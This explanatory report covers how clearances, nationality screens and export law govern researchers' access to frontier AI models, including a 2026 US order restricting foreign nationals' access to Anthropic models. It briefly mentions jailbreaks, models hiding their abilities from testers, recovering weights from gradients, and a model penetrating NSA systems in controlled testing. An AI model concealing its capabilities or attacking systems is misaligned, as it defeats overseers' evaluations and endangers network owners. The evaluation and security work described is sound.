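# Security clearance and nationality screening of researchers seeking frontier model access

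## What frontier model access involves and who is screened for it

Governments and AI companies increasingly screen the people who work with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A screen is any rule or review that decides whether a person may have access, based on factors such as citizenship, a security clearance or ties to other countries. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered a nationality screen that cut off foreign researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, from the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), covered every foreign national, including the company's own employees.

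These rules strongly affect safety research, which is work to find, measure or reduce the ways a model could cause serious harm. Safety researchers often need more access to a model than paying customers get, and sometimes they need access to the parts its developer guards most closely.

### Levels of access

The most limited level of access is the public interface, either a chat window or a paid connection through which a program sends text to the model. A researcher with only this access can still look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, but cannot reliably learn how dangerous the underlying model is. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guardrails on a released product can hide the full extent of the model's capabilities, and that limits on the number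 of queries may rule out statistically significant results. Any danger the researcher does find is also in a product that customers can already use.

To measure the most a model can do, testers need a version with the safeguards removed. Developers call this version "helpful-only" because it hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. If testers ask the ordinary version to help with a cyberattack and it refuses, they can't tell whether it could have helped. The helpful-only version answers, and they can grade the answer. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 roughly illustrate the difference. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, reported that Fable 5 is Mythos with extra guardrails, and DW described Fable 5 as widely available and Mythos 5 as mostly restricted to vetted organisations.

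Pre-release testing informs the decision to release a model, so testers need access to an internal version that customers don't have yet. A typical task is to check whether the model is hiding what it can do. For that, testers want the raw chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer, which can help them tell whether the model is unable to do something or is holding back. They may also want checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A background review that takes a month would exclude a person from a week-long test.

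The deepest access is to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and to the code and data used to train it. Researchers who study a model's internals use the weights to read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and look for patterns that accompany lying. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) to bring out abilities that prompting had not revealed. The training data and code let researchers check what hazardous material the model learned from and whether the developer's filters worked.

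This level of access worries security staff most because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. But it is possible, at least partly, to let outsiders study the weights without giving them a copy. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders run whatever analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that a determined evaluator could infer a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to each next word, and that access to activations and gradients (measures of how the output would shift if a weight changed) might in the worst case allow someone to recover weights.

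Writers on the subject usually classify access by colour. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, and white-box access opens all of them. These categories describe how much of a model someone can see, which is a poor guide to how much harm that person could do. Someone planning a cyberattack would want a helpful-only model far more than a set of gradients, yet Charnock and colleagues class the helpful-only model as black-box access because the tester only sends inputs and reads outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts the same model under "outside-the-box" access, along with source code and training data.

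### Who does safety research

Only company staff routinely work near all of these levels. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models by agreement with the developers. Governments also have their own testers. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Academics without an agreement with a developer can use only the public product or models whose makers have published the weights.

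Several of these groups may work on one model. In the weeks before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Outsiders can do this kind of testing without seeing any weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outsiders' access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion, with access to source code, training data and internal test results "highly limited". A foreign national kept out of a company by screening can't simply continue the same work at a university or an independent evaluator, because jobs there usually give less access to the model.

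### Foreign-born, foreign national, foreign person

Arguments about screening tend to run several categories of people together, and the differences between them decide who loses access.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This figure is at best a loose upper limit on the share that a citizenship rule would exclude, because both groups include US citizens. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Foreign-Born* applies "foreign-born" to anyone who was not a US citizen at birth, including people who have since been naturalised. "Foreign-educated" is an even looser guide to citizenship, since someone who has been American from birth may have studied abroad.

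A non-citizen is anyone without US citizenship, from a student on a visa to a permanent resident (a green card holder, who may stay indefinitely). Rules differ in how they treat permanent residents. US export law uses the term "foreign person", and eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person*, which defines it for arms exports, excludes permanent residents and certain protected refugees and people with asylum. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* give the same exceptions for "deemed exports", the Commerce Department's term for releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

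The Energy Department, which owns the national laboratories, counts permanent residents as "foreign nationals." The department's *Frequently Asked Questions for DOE O 142.3B Change 1*, written for an earlier version of its access order, explains that this is because they are not citizens. Berkeley Lab, one of those laboratories, also treats them as foreign nationals under the current order.

Only U.S. citizens are eligible for security clearances. In rare cases, the government may grant a limited authorisation to a non-citizen with a skill it urgently needs, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*.

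| Person | Commerce Department export rules | Energy Department laboratories | Citizenship test for a clearance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naturalised US citizen | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Met |
| Dual national, one citizenship American | Outside the rule | Exempt | Met |
| Green-card holder | Outside the rule | Foreign national | Not met |
| Protected refugee or person with asylum, no green card | Outside the rule | Foreign national | Not met |
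| Visa holder, one foreign citizenship | Foreign person | Foreign national | Not met |
| Visa holder, two foreign citizenships | Foreign person, assigned to the country whose citizenship or permanent residence came last | Foreign national, under the rules for the more restricted country | Not met |

Screening is least consistent for people with ties to more than one country. For a researcher who was born in China, became a British citizen and now works in California on a visa, the Commerce Department looks to the latest citizenship, so showing this person controlled technology counts as an export to Britain. Under the State Department's arms-export rules, according to Boston College's staff guide *Key Definitions*, a release counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship. Berkeley Lab considers birthplace and organisational affiliations as well as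 citizenship. The researcher could pass the Commerce Department's screen but be held up at the other two because of their ties to China.

Boston College also remarks that people often use "foreign person" and "foreign national" as synonyms, as accounts of the June order did. Anthropic's statement used "foreign national", while Just Security, describing the same letter, used "foreign person". The choice of term could determine whether a green-card holder's work the next day was legal. The text of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out of His Own Company's Most Powerful AI* contradicts its headline, because the scientist, Andrej Karpathy, reportedly holds a green card and so fell outside the order. Anthropic declined to confirm details about individual staff.

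### What the screens examine and what they are for

Developers and governments fear that someone given access might steal a model's weights, leak a dangerous finding, or misuse a model that lacks safeguards. A dangerous finding could be a working method of getting around a model's filters, which a tester can discover without access to the weights. As an example of misuse, Charnock and colleagues describe a malicious evaluator who uses the helpful-only version of a model to help with a cyberattack. Screens fall into four types by what they examine, and each type addresses some of these risks better than others.

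Legal status screening checks a person's citizenship, residence and sometimes place of birth. Export rules work this way, and so does the first sorting of visitors at a national laboratory. The screening aims to keep technology from reaching particular countries by treating a person as a likely channel to one of them. In its FAQs, the Bureau of Industry and Security defends the practice by saying that nothing passes on technical know-how as well as working side by side in a laboratory. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish which people would pass the knowledge on to a foreign state. The main advantage of screening by status is that an employer can do it quickly, but it will miss a citizen who means to sell a model's weights and exclude a foreign national who would never have tried to take them.

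A security clearance is a government finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. Its legal basis, Federal Register's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), concerns the protection of national secrets, so a clearance mainly addresses the risk that someone will leak findings, and only those the government has classified. A test of whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon might produce classified findings. A company's proprietary weights do not become classified merely because they are valuable. Citizenship only makes a person eligible to be considered for a clearance. Investigators then assess the individual under guidelines that, according to Just Security, cover matters such as foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability.

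Individual review of ties and conduct can do much the same even when no classified information is involved, and employers can apply it to citizens too. One model comes from the arms-export rules, under which some employers screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries: regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) combines this type with a status screen, since nationality determines which applicants go through counterintelligence checks and how thorough those checks are. Of the four types, individual review seems best suited to preventing theft and deliberate misuse, because reviewers look for whatever might lead a particular person to betray an employer. It is also slow and depends on the reviewer's judgement.

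Just Security proposes matching the depth of review to the level of access. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models, or who test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber dangers, would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. This is sensible security and far gentler than a ban, but it would particularly affect safety researchers, because much of their job is querying unreleased models, testing for dangerous abilities and working with the safeguards off. They would often start in the middle or top tier, while an engineer on the consumer product might spend a whole career in the lightest.

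After-the-fact investigation examines what people did once they had access, usually through logs. Just Security recommends that AI companies record both what staff type into internal models and what the models return, because a model can generate controlled information on demand, which a record of opened files would not show. Logs apply to everyone regardless of nationality and may deter all three kinds of harm, but they cannot recover weights that have already been taken. The most severe form of investigation is a criminal case, such as those the US Justice Department brought against scientists under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022.

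Even perfect screening doesn't limit what an approved person can take away. Charnock and colleagues list personnel screening as one safeguard among many, alongside accounts that expire on a set date, access restricted to what a role requires, rooms where evaluators read documents on site, and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's own servers. Some of these address risks that nationality rules would miss, such as an evaluator who works for several American companies and carries know-how from one to the next. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak information and expect such measures to contain most of the risk. They base this largely on practice in other industries, where the asset being protected is rarely a file that anyone can run once they have copied it.

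## How security clearances decide who may do classified safety work

A researcher cannot apply alone for a US security clearance. A government agency, or a company with a contract for classified work, has to sponsor the application and show that the job requires access to classified information. An AI developer with no such contract cannot get its staff cleared, however dangerous its models are. A sponsoring company also needs a "facility clearance", a finding that its owners and senior managers pose no unacceptable risk. A small evaluator with a foreign director or foreign funders may have trouble getting one, even before any of its staff apply for their own clearances.

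### From questionnaire to appeal

The applicant completes a long questionnaire, known for many years as Standard Form 86. It asks for about ten years of addresses, jobs and study, and about relatives, foreign travel, debts, drug use and any police record. It also asks about close or continuing contact with foreign nationals, which for an AI researcher can include former classmates and regular co-authors. Lying on the form is a federal crime, and it often harms an application more than the fact the applicant wanted to hide.

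Investigators then check the answers against criminal, credit and other records. For a top-secret clearance, which covers information whose release could do "exceptionally grave" damage, they also interview the applicant and people such as colleagues and neighbours. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work and is responsible for 85 per cent of federal clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

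An official called an adjudicator decides whether to grant a clearance, following Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which the Director of National Intelligence put into effect in 2017. The directive has thirteen guidelines, each listing facts that raise concern and facts that may offset them. The adjudicator weighs the person's whole history and must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, so a researcher who has done nothing wrong can still be denied a clearance.

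The guideline on foreign influence probably causes AI researchers the most difficulty. It concerns relatives, friends, colleagues and property abroad through which another government could put pressure on the applicant. The country matters as well as the closeness of the tie, so a researcher with parents in Beijing has a harder case than one with parents in Toronto. Applicants can answer the concern by showing that contact is rare, or that their ties to the United States are so deep that they would resolve any conflict of interest in its favour.

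Foreign preference is about the applicant's own acts. Working for a foreign government or failing to disclose a foreign passport can count as a sign of putting another country first. Dual citizenship alone doesn't disqualify anyone.

Under the financial guideline, adjudicators look for unpaid debts, unfiled tax returns and wealth the applicant can't explain, because someone short of money may be tempted to sell secrets. The drug guideline follows federal law, so using recreational cannabis bought lawfully in California can still count against an applicant. Adjudicators ask how recent the use was and whether it is likely to happen again. A federal statute separately bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses illegal drugs.

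Screening continues after approval. Investigators used to re-examine people with top-secret clearances about every five years. Continuous vetting replaced this with automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, which alert security staff when something changes. ClearanceJobs reports about 984,000 contractor staff in DCSA's programme, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies nearly four million people. Some hold public trust positions that involve no classified information, so the number with clearances is lower. The Director of National Intelligence counted about 4.2 million people eligible for classified access in October 2019, including those outside DCSA's programme. An unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new contract. The backlog of alerts that need investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0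 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government.

If an adjudicator intends to deny a clearance to a contractor's employee, the employee receives a written statement of reasons. They can reply, request a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, and go to an appeal board if they lose. Federal employees have their own appeal routes. The courts offer little further recourse, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and left the judgement about risk to the executive branch.

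### Citizenship and nuclear secrets

The citizenship requirement comes from section 3.1 of Executive Order 12968, which a president could change without Congress. Section 2.6 allows an exception for non-citizens with special expertise when the agency has a compelling reason, but limits their access to one specified project. Investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. The person may see nothing more sensitive than what the United States would release to their country of citizenship.

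For contractors' staff, this exception is a limited access authorisation, which allows access up to the secret level but excludes intelligence information, communications security and nuclear-weapon data. A British specialist in deceptive AI could in principle use one to work on a secret-level test that the United States is willing to share with Britain. A Chinese citizen with the same skills would have almost no chance, because the United States releases so little classified information to China.

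The Atomic Energy Act creates a separate category of information called Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. The Energy Department controls access to it through its own two clearances. A Q clearance requires roughly the same investigation as top secret and gives people access to the most sensitive weapons data if their work requires it. An L clearance requires a lighter investigation and gives access to less of the data.

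Officials ordinarily have to decide to classify information, but the government treats Restricted Data as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out unaided. Critics have long disputed whether this is constitutional. Under the government's interpretation, if a model produced a correct and previously secret detail of a nuclear bomb design, it would have generated classified information on a company's own computers, possibly in front of a tester with no clearance.

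### How long a clearance takes

The average top-secret application for a contractor's employee now takes 243 days. It takes 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. A secret clearance takes 197 days. DCSA officials presented these figures to an advisory committee in 2026, and ClearanceJobs reported them.

Other official figures look much better. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* announced the fastest investigations in more than a decade, with an average of 57 days for top-secret cases. The next quarter's figure was 60 days, down from a peak of 157. These averages cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Researchers with relatives and earlier careers abroad are probably overrepresented in that tenth, because investigators have more to check in places where they have less access.

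Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that 86 per cent of the official timeliness figures it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 per cent or more. The 243-day average comes from a newer counting method that the GAO did not test. It is the best available guide to how long an AI company's employee would wait, but it is approximate.

Anthropic's 2026 releases give a sense of what such a wait means. Suppose an employer had opened a researcher's top-secret case on the day Mythos 5 was released, and each stage had taken the average time.

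| Date | Model release | The researcher's application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Employer opens the case |
| 29 June | | Investigation begins |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Investigation in its tenth week |
| 4 October | | Investigation ends, adjudication begins |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Adjudication in its sixth week |
| 7 February 2027 | | Decision |

The intervals between releases were 84 and 69 days, both shorter than the 97-day investigation alone. An investigation at the 60-day pace would have finished before the release of Mythos 5.1, but the adjudication would still have ended after it. To have the researcher ready for the launch of Mythos 5, the employer would have had to start on 9 October 2025.

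Delay is less of a problem for an organisation that plans ahead. A clearance belongs to a person and can be used for successive models, and moving a cleared worker between posts within the Department of War takes up to two days. Most new staff can also start work before the final decision. The recruitment-site guide *DCSA Processing Times* gives an average of 23 days for a preliminary decision on top-secret-level posts. Starting work does not in itself give staff access to classified information, though, and an interim secret clearance does not give access to Restricted Data. The long wait mainly affects people who have never been vetted, such as an academic whose expertise is urgently needed because a new model has acquired an unexpected ability.

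Agencies that test models have the same difficulty. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). AI may shorten the queue. A DCSA official spoke of cutting background checks from "months to hours" by having AI make many small decisions and pass them up to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The 243-day average does not yet reflect such a gain, and adjudication takes up more than half of that time.

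### Where clearance already controls work on models

CISA's backlog matters because the agency helps run the main classified test of frontier models. President Trump created the test with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the full order, which is in force. It gave 60 days to the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The process also sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models cross it.

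Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask whether a model under development is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

The order does not require a clearance to work on a covered model at the company that built it. But the benchmark is classified, so anyone who wants to examine the tests or the threshold needs one. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much an uncleared engineer learns about why a model crossed the threshold. The 30-day window is far too short to clear anyone new, so whoever tests a model in that time will almost certainly have held a clearance before the company offered access.

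The threshold covers only cyber abilities. A researcher studying whether a model deceives its users needs no clearance under this order, unless the work uses the classified benchmark.

A second White House directive followed three days later. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers AI in defence and intelligence and required the NSA and other agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, "at appropriate classification levels", within 120 days (by 3 October). It also offers companies help with vetting their staff. The head of the government's personnel office had until the same date to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of experts from outside government who could help with AI security problems when needed.

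The memorandum is in force, but it only orders efforts to begin, and a working reserve is still some way off. It does not mention clearance or citizenship for members. If the government sponsored members for clearance when they joined, the reserve could solve much of the timing problem, because an outside specialist in model deception would already be cleared when a difficult model arrived. If the government waited until it needed them, they could work only on unclassified questions for most of a year.

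Classified work with frontier models is already under way. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was using versions of Mythos despite the Pentagon's legal dispute with Anthropic. The agency has also tested Mythos 5 against its own systems. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the test public, saying that the NSA's director had reported the model getting into almost all of the agency's cyber systems within several hours. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* described the work as controlled testing.

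### Tests that use secrets, and results nobody else can check

Some safety questions cannot be answered well without classified information. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires people with access to weapons data, because they can tell whether its answers are right. The test questions can also be sensitive, since a well-chosen set would show an outsider which steps are hard. A test like the NSA's on Mythos 5 produces a list of weaknesses in government networks. Publishing any of this for the sake of scientific openness would be reckless.

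Cleared testers can sometimes share useful information without revealing the secrets behind it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's weapons agency, began testing a Claude model in a top-secret setting in 2024. It later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate worrying nuclear questions from innocent ones, classified at a level the company's staff could see. Anthropic's engineers, who could not have read the underlying weapons data, used the list to build an automatic filter. In 2025 the company announced that the filter had sorted conversations with 96 per cent accuracy in early tests.

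This works when the cleared side has made no mistake. If the warning signs omitted an important route to a weapon, an uncleared chemist who might have noticed cannot check the list against the classified information behind it. The Mythos 5 test raises similar doubts, because outsiders have only a senator's summary of a general's report. A security researcher would ask whether the model started with a password or inside the network, how much help its operators gave, and what "almost all" means. Depending on the answers, the result could be alarming or routine.

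The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch an error. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. This would add a second opinion, but the people giving it would also need clearances, so the proposal would do little for foreign or uncleared experts.

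*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects more broadly to a threshold based on criteria that no one outside can see. It contrasts this with the European Union, where the AI Office's legal powers to evaluate models and appoint independent experts are published. It accepts that governments may have good reasons to examine models, and that vetting experts before giving them deeper access can be sensible. A compromise seems possible in which the government keeps the test questions secret but publishes what kind of ability it measures, how testers set up the model and how uncertain the result is. Uncleared experts could then criticise the method, even if they could not repeat the test.

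### The NSA's proposal for cryptography

All these arrangements protect the government's own secrets. In December 2026, Reuters reported an NSA proposal that would extend clearances to research at private companies. Two unnamed sources said the agency is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold US clearances for sensitive cryptography work (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Reuters via Geo News, 2026). They said it also wants to see significant code-breaking findings first and to limit customers' use of commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption.

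The NSA's proposed rules are not in force. The agency has shared them with AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Even so, Reuters' sources said that the agency had asked Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to stop using AI for cryptography research for now, and that all three had agreed. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's since November.

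The proposal would affect safety research, because checking whether a model can break widely used encryption is a test for a dangerous capability. The security case for control is stronger here than in most fields, because a working attack on common encryption could expose banking and private messages, and whoever learns of it can use it without stealing any model weights. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the labs had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide who sees such work and when.

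The legal basis is less clear. Outside the nuclear field, officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A flaw that a mathematician finds using an employer's own model, under no government contract, would not normally qualify. The NSA would probably need an agreement with the companies or new legal authority. It has asked for voluntary cooperation before, and in the early 1980s some American cryptographers sent it their papers before publication. Compulsory clearance would go much further, and Reuters notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

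Opponents of controls on AI encryption research doubt that the controls would work. Industry figures and independent experts argue that they would harm national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Reuters, expects foreign AI companies to continue the research that Americans had to stop: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." This objection is strong against a lasting ban on uncleared researchers, but weaker against a delay of a few weeks while software makers repair a specific flaw, since even a short lead helps defenders. However, a clearance rule is poorly suited to such a short delay, because an uncleared cryptographer who could help with the repair would wait about eight months for permission.

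The wait could be permanent for foreign cryptographers. One of Reuters' sources said some non-Americans could have their own work classified and then lose the right to read it. Companies that employ them would have to seek exemptions or reserve the research for American staff. The existing exception, a limited access authorisation, would help few of these cryptographers because it excludes intelligence information and communications security, and the NSA could plausibly treat a new way of breaking codes as either.

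## How export law treats showing technology to a foreign researcher

Security clearances protect classified information, but model weights and training code are usually a company's private property, and export law is the main federal limit on which foreigners may see them. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), mostly cover technology with both civilian and military uses. Under these rules, an engineer in San Francisco who explains a controlled process to a Chinese colleague at the next desk has exported it to China. The employer must determine beforehand whether it needs a licence, and a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

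### Working out whether a licence is necessary

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* limits the deemed-export rule to "'technology' or source code (but not object code)". Source code is a program as people write it, and object code is the version a machine runs. Technology is, roughly, the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. Many controls cover only "required" technology, the part responsible for what makes the product sensitive. A talk on how neural networks learn would not count as required technology, even though engineers can use neural networks to guide missiles.

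The employer then looks for the technology on the Commerce Control List, whose numbered entries show which destinations require a licence. Technology that isn't on the list seldom needs one. Published information isn't subject to the EAR, so a foreign researcher can read a journal article or download a model whose maker has released the weights without a licence.

Technology is released when a foreign person actually learns it. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a staff guide from a national laboratory in California, gives examples of releases that include reading plans, talking or writing about the technology, and some hands-on training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't count the mere ability to open a file as a release. If a Chinese engineer has the password to a server of controlled designs, no release happens until they open one, though few employers would want to rely on this distinction.

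A foreign researcher's most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines which country's licence rules apply. If that status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment links to decide where the researcher has "stronger ties", according to its *Deemed exports*. Similar rules apply once the technology is abroad. If an American developer sends controlled technology to an evaluator in London that employs an Indian engineer, the London firm may need a licence before showing it to the engineer, as if it were sending the technology to India.

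One exception to the licence requirement lets foreign staff from many countries receive certain technology after giving a written assurance that they won't pass it to people from restricted countries. Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, the largest group of foreign-trained elite AI researchers.

### The licence application

Each application covers one foreign person. The employer describes the technology and the job and encloses a résumé, which officials read for signs that the person might pass the technology on. Approval usually comes with conditions. BIS can require the employer to follow the safeguards in its technology control plan (written rules on who may access controlled technology) and can limit the person to the technology named in the licence. A researcher hired to study one controlled system may therefore need a new licence to work on another.

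While the application is pending, the employer must keep the person away from the controlled work but can give them other work. A 1995 executive order gives the agencies 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, though time the employer spends answering questions may not count toward that limit. Ninety days is much shorter than the eight months for a top-secret clearance, but longer than either interval between Anthropic's Mythos releases in 2026.

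New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains that several kinds of work visa require the employer to certify in the petition whether the job will need an export licence. A chip company can answer by checking its designs against the export control list, but an AI developer has more trouble because some of the information a tester will see doesn't exist until the model produces it.

### The stricter rules for weapons

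The State Department runs a separate system for weapons and military know-how, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Its list includes technical data on nuclear weapons and on biological agents altered to cause more casualties. The nationality test in 22 C.F.R. § 120.50 counts past citizenships as well as current ones.

Some employers go further than the regulation, which mentions only citizenship and residence. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* lists country of birth among the factors the State Department considers. Anyone who followed the guide literally would treat a researcher born in Shanghai to British parents as Chinese, even if that researcher had never held a Chinese passport.

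The State Department has a policy of denying employers' applications for Chinese nationals. Because past citizenship counts, a researcher who gave up a Chinese passport for a Canadian one years ago could face the same policy. Foreign companies that screen their own staff can use a limited alternative route, but it doesn't help a Chinese citizen working at a laboratory in California.

Individual researchers can go to prison for breaking these rules. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from an Air Force drone project. He received a four-year sentence.

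### Reading weights and training code

The only rule to list model weights as a controlled technology lasted less than two years, and the government never enforced it. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, mainly to limit exports of advanced chips worldwide. The rule also created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

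The entry stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed entry 4E091.

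It is now unclear whether export law treats model weights as technology or as object code. BIS had classified them under 4E091, where the E marks the technology category, so it had treated them as information a person could receive. But a file of weights looks more like object code, since a machine runs it and a person who reads the numbers learns almost nothing. If weights are object code, letting a foreign colleague in California copy them isn't a deemed export, although sending the same file to China would still be an export. If they are technology, the employer has to determine which controlled product they are required for, and there may be no good answer for a general-purpose model.

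For now, a Chinese citizen at an American company can probably study a model's weights without an export licence, even though weights are what developers most want to protect. The exception is when BIS has sent the company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company for specified exports. BIS could change this with another rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests using 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the list, to publish technical thresholds. Developers would then at least know before hiring someone whether the job needed a licence.

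Training code is simpler to classify because the definition explicitly includes source code, so showing it to a foreign person is a release. The release needs a licence only if the code falls under an entry on the list. Ordinary code for training a language model probably doesn't, but a tool for designing advanced chips might. An employer would have to check such tools separately, and the simplest precaution is to give access only to researchers who need them.

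### Using a model over the internet

A researcher who types questions into a model sees neither its weights nor its source code. For years BIS did not treat this kind of remote use as an export, and companies that sold software over the internet relied on three opinions in which it said so.

In the earliest, BIS (2009) reasoned that companies renting out computing power ship no goods, software or technology to the customer, so the service falls outside the EAR and the provider needn't ask about nationality. However, manuals or technical help that aren't public could still be controlled technology. A provider also needs a licence, whatever the user's nationality, if it knows that its service will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability.

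The 2011 opinion concerned a cloud company's foreign network administrators, who might see controlled files that customers had stored. According to Export Law Blog, BIS decided that the company was not the exporter of its customers' files, so it made no deemed export if an administrator saw them. This reasoning gives an AI developer little protection, because its foreign staff see the developer's own weights and code.

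BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers the case closest to how people use an AI model. A company wanted to let foreign customers run programs on its servers without downloading them. The opinion found no export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context". The lawyer DeButts (2014) wrote that it completed the guidance for companies selling online software. The reservation about technology must have seemed minor at the time, since an online spreadsheet only returns the customer's own data, but a language model can return instructions the customer never had.

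None of this binds the State Department. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) observed that BIS was the only major export agency that had issued formal guidance on cloud computing.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic treated access through an interface as an export, even though all three opinions were still on BIS's website. Mayer Brown calls this novel and cites a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, as evidence that BIS lacked the power, since Congress would not need to authorise control of remote use if BIS could already control it. The bill is suggestive but not decisive evidence, because legislators also write bills to settle doubts. The opinions also have a weakness as a defence, because each answered one company's question and none concerned a program that can write a working cyberattack. The 2009 opinion warns that different facts may lead to different obligations.

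Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading of the letter, that BIS was trying to control what these models could produce rather than AI models in general. This reading fits the 2014 opinion better, since it treats the technology that reaches the user as the export. But it would justify controls on particular outputs far more easily than a ban on every foreign person's use of a model.

The bill would give BIS clear authority to regulate a foreign person's access to controlled items through a network, including the internet, according to the congressional summary on CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act*. Because the summary refers to a foreign person, the power might extend to a visa holder in California as well as a customer in Shanghai. BIS would still have to write rules on which models and people need licences.

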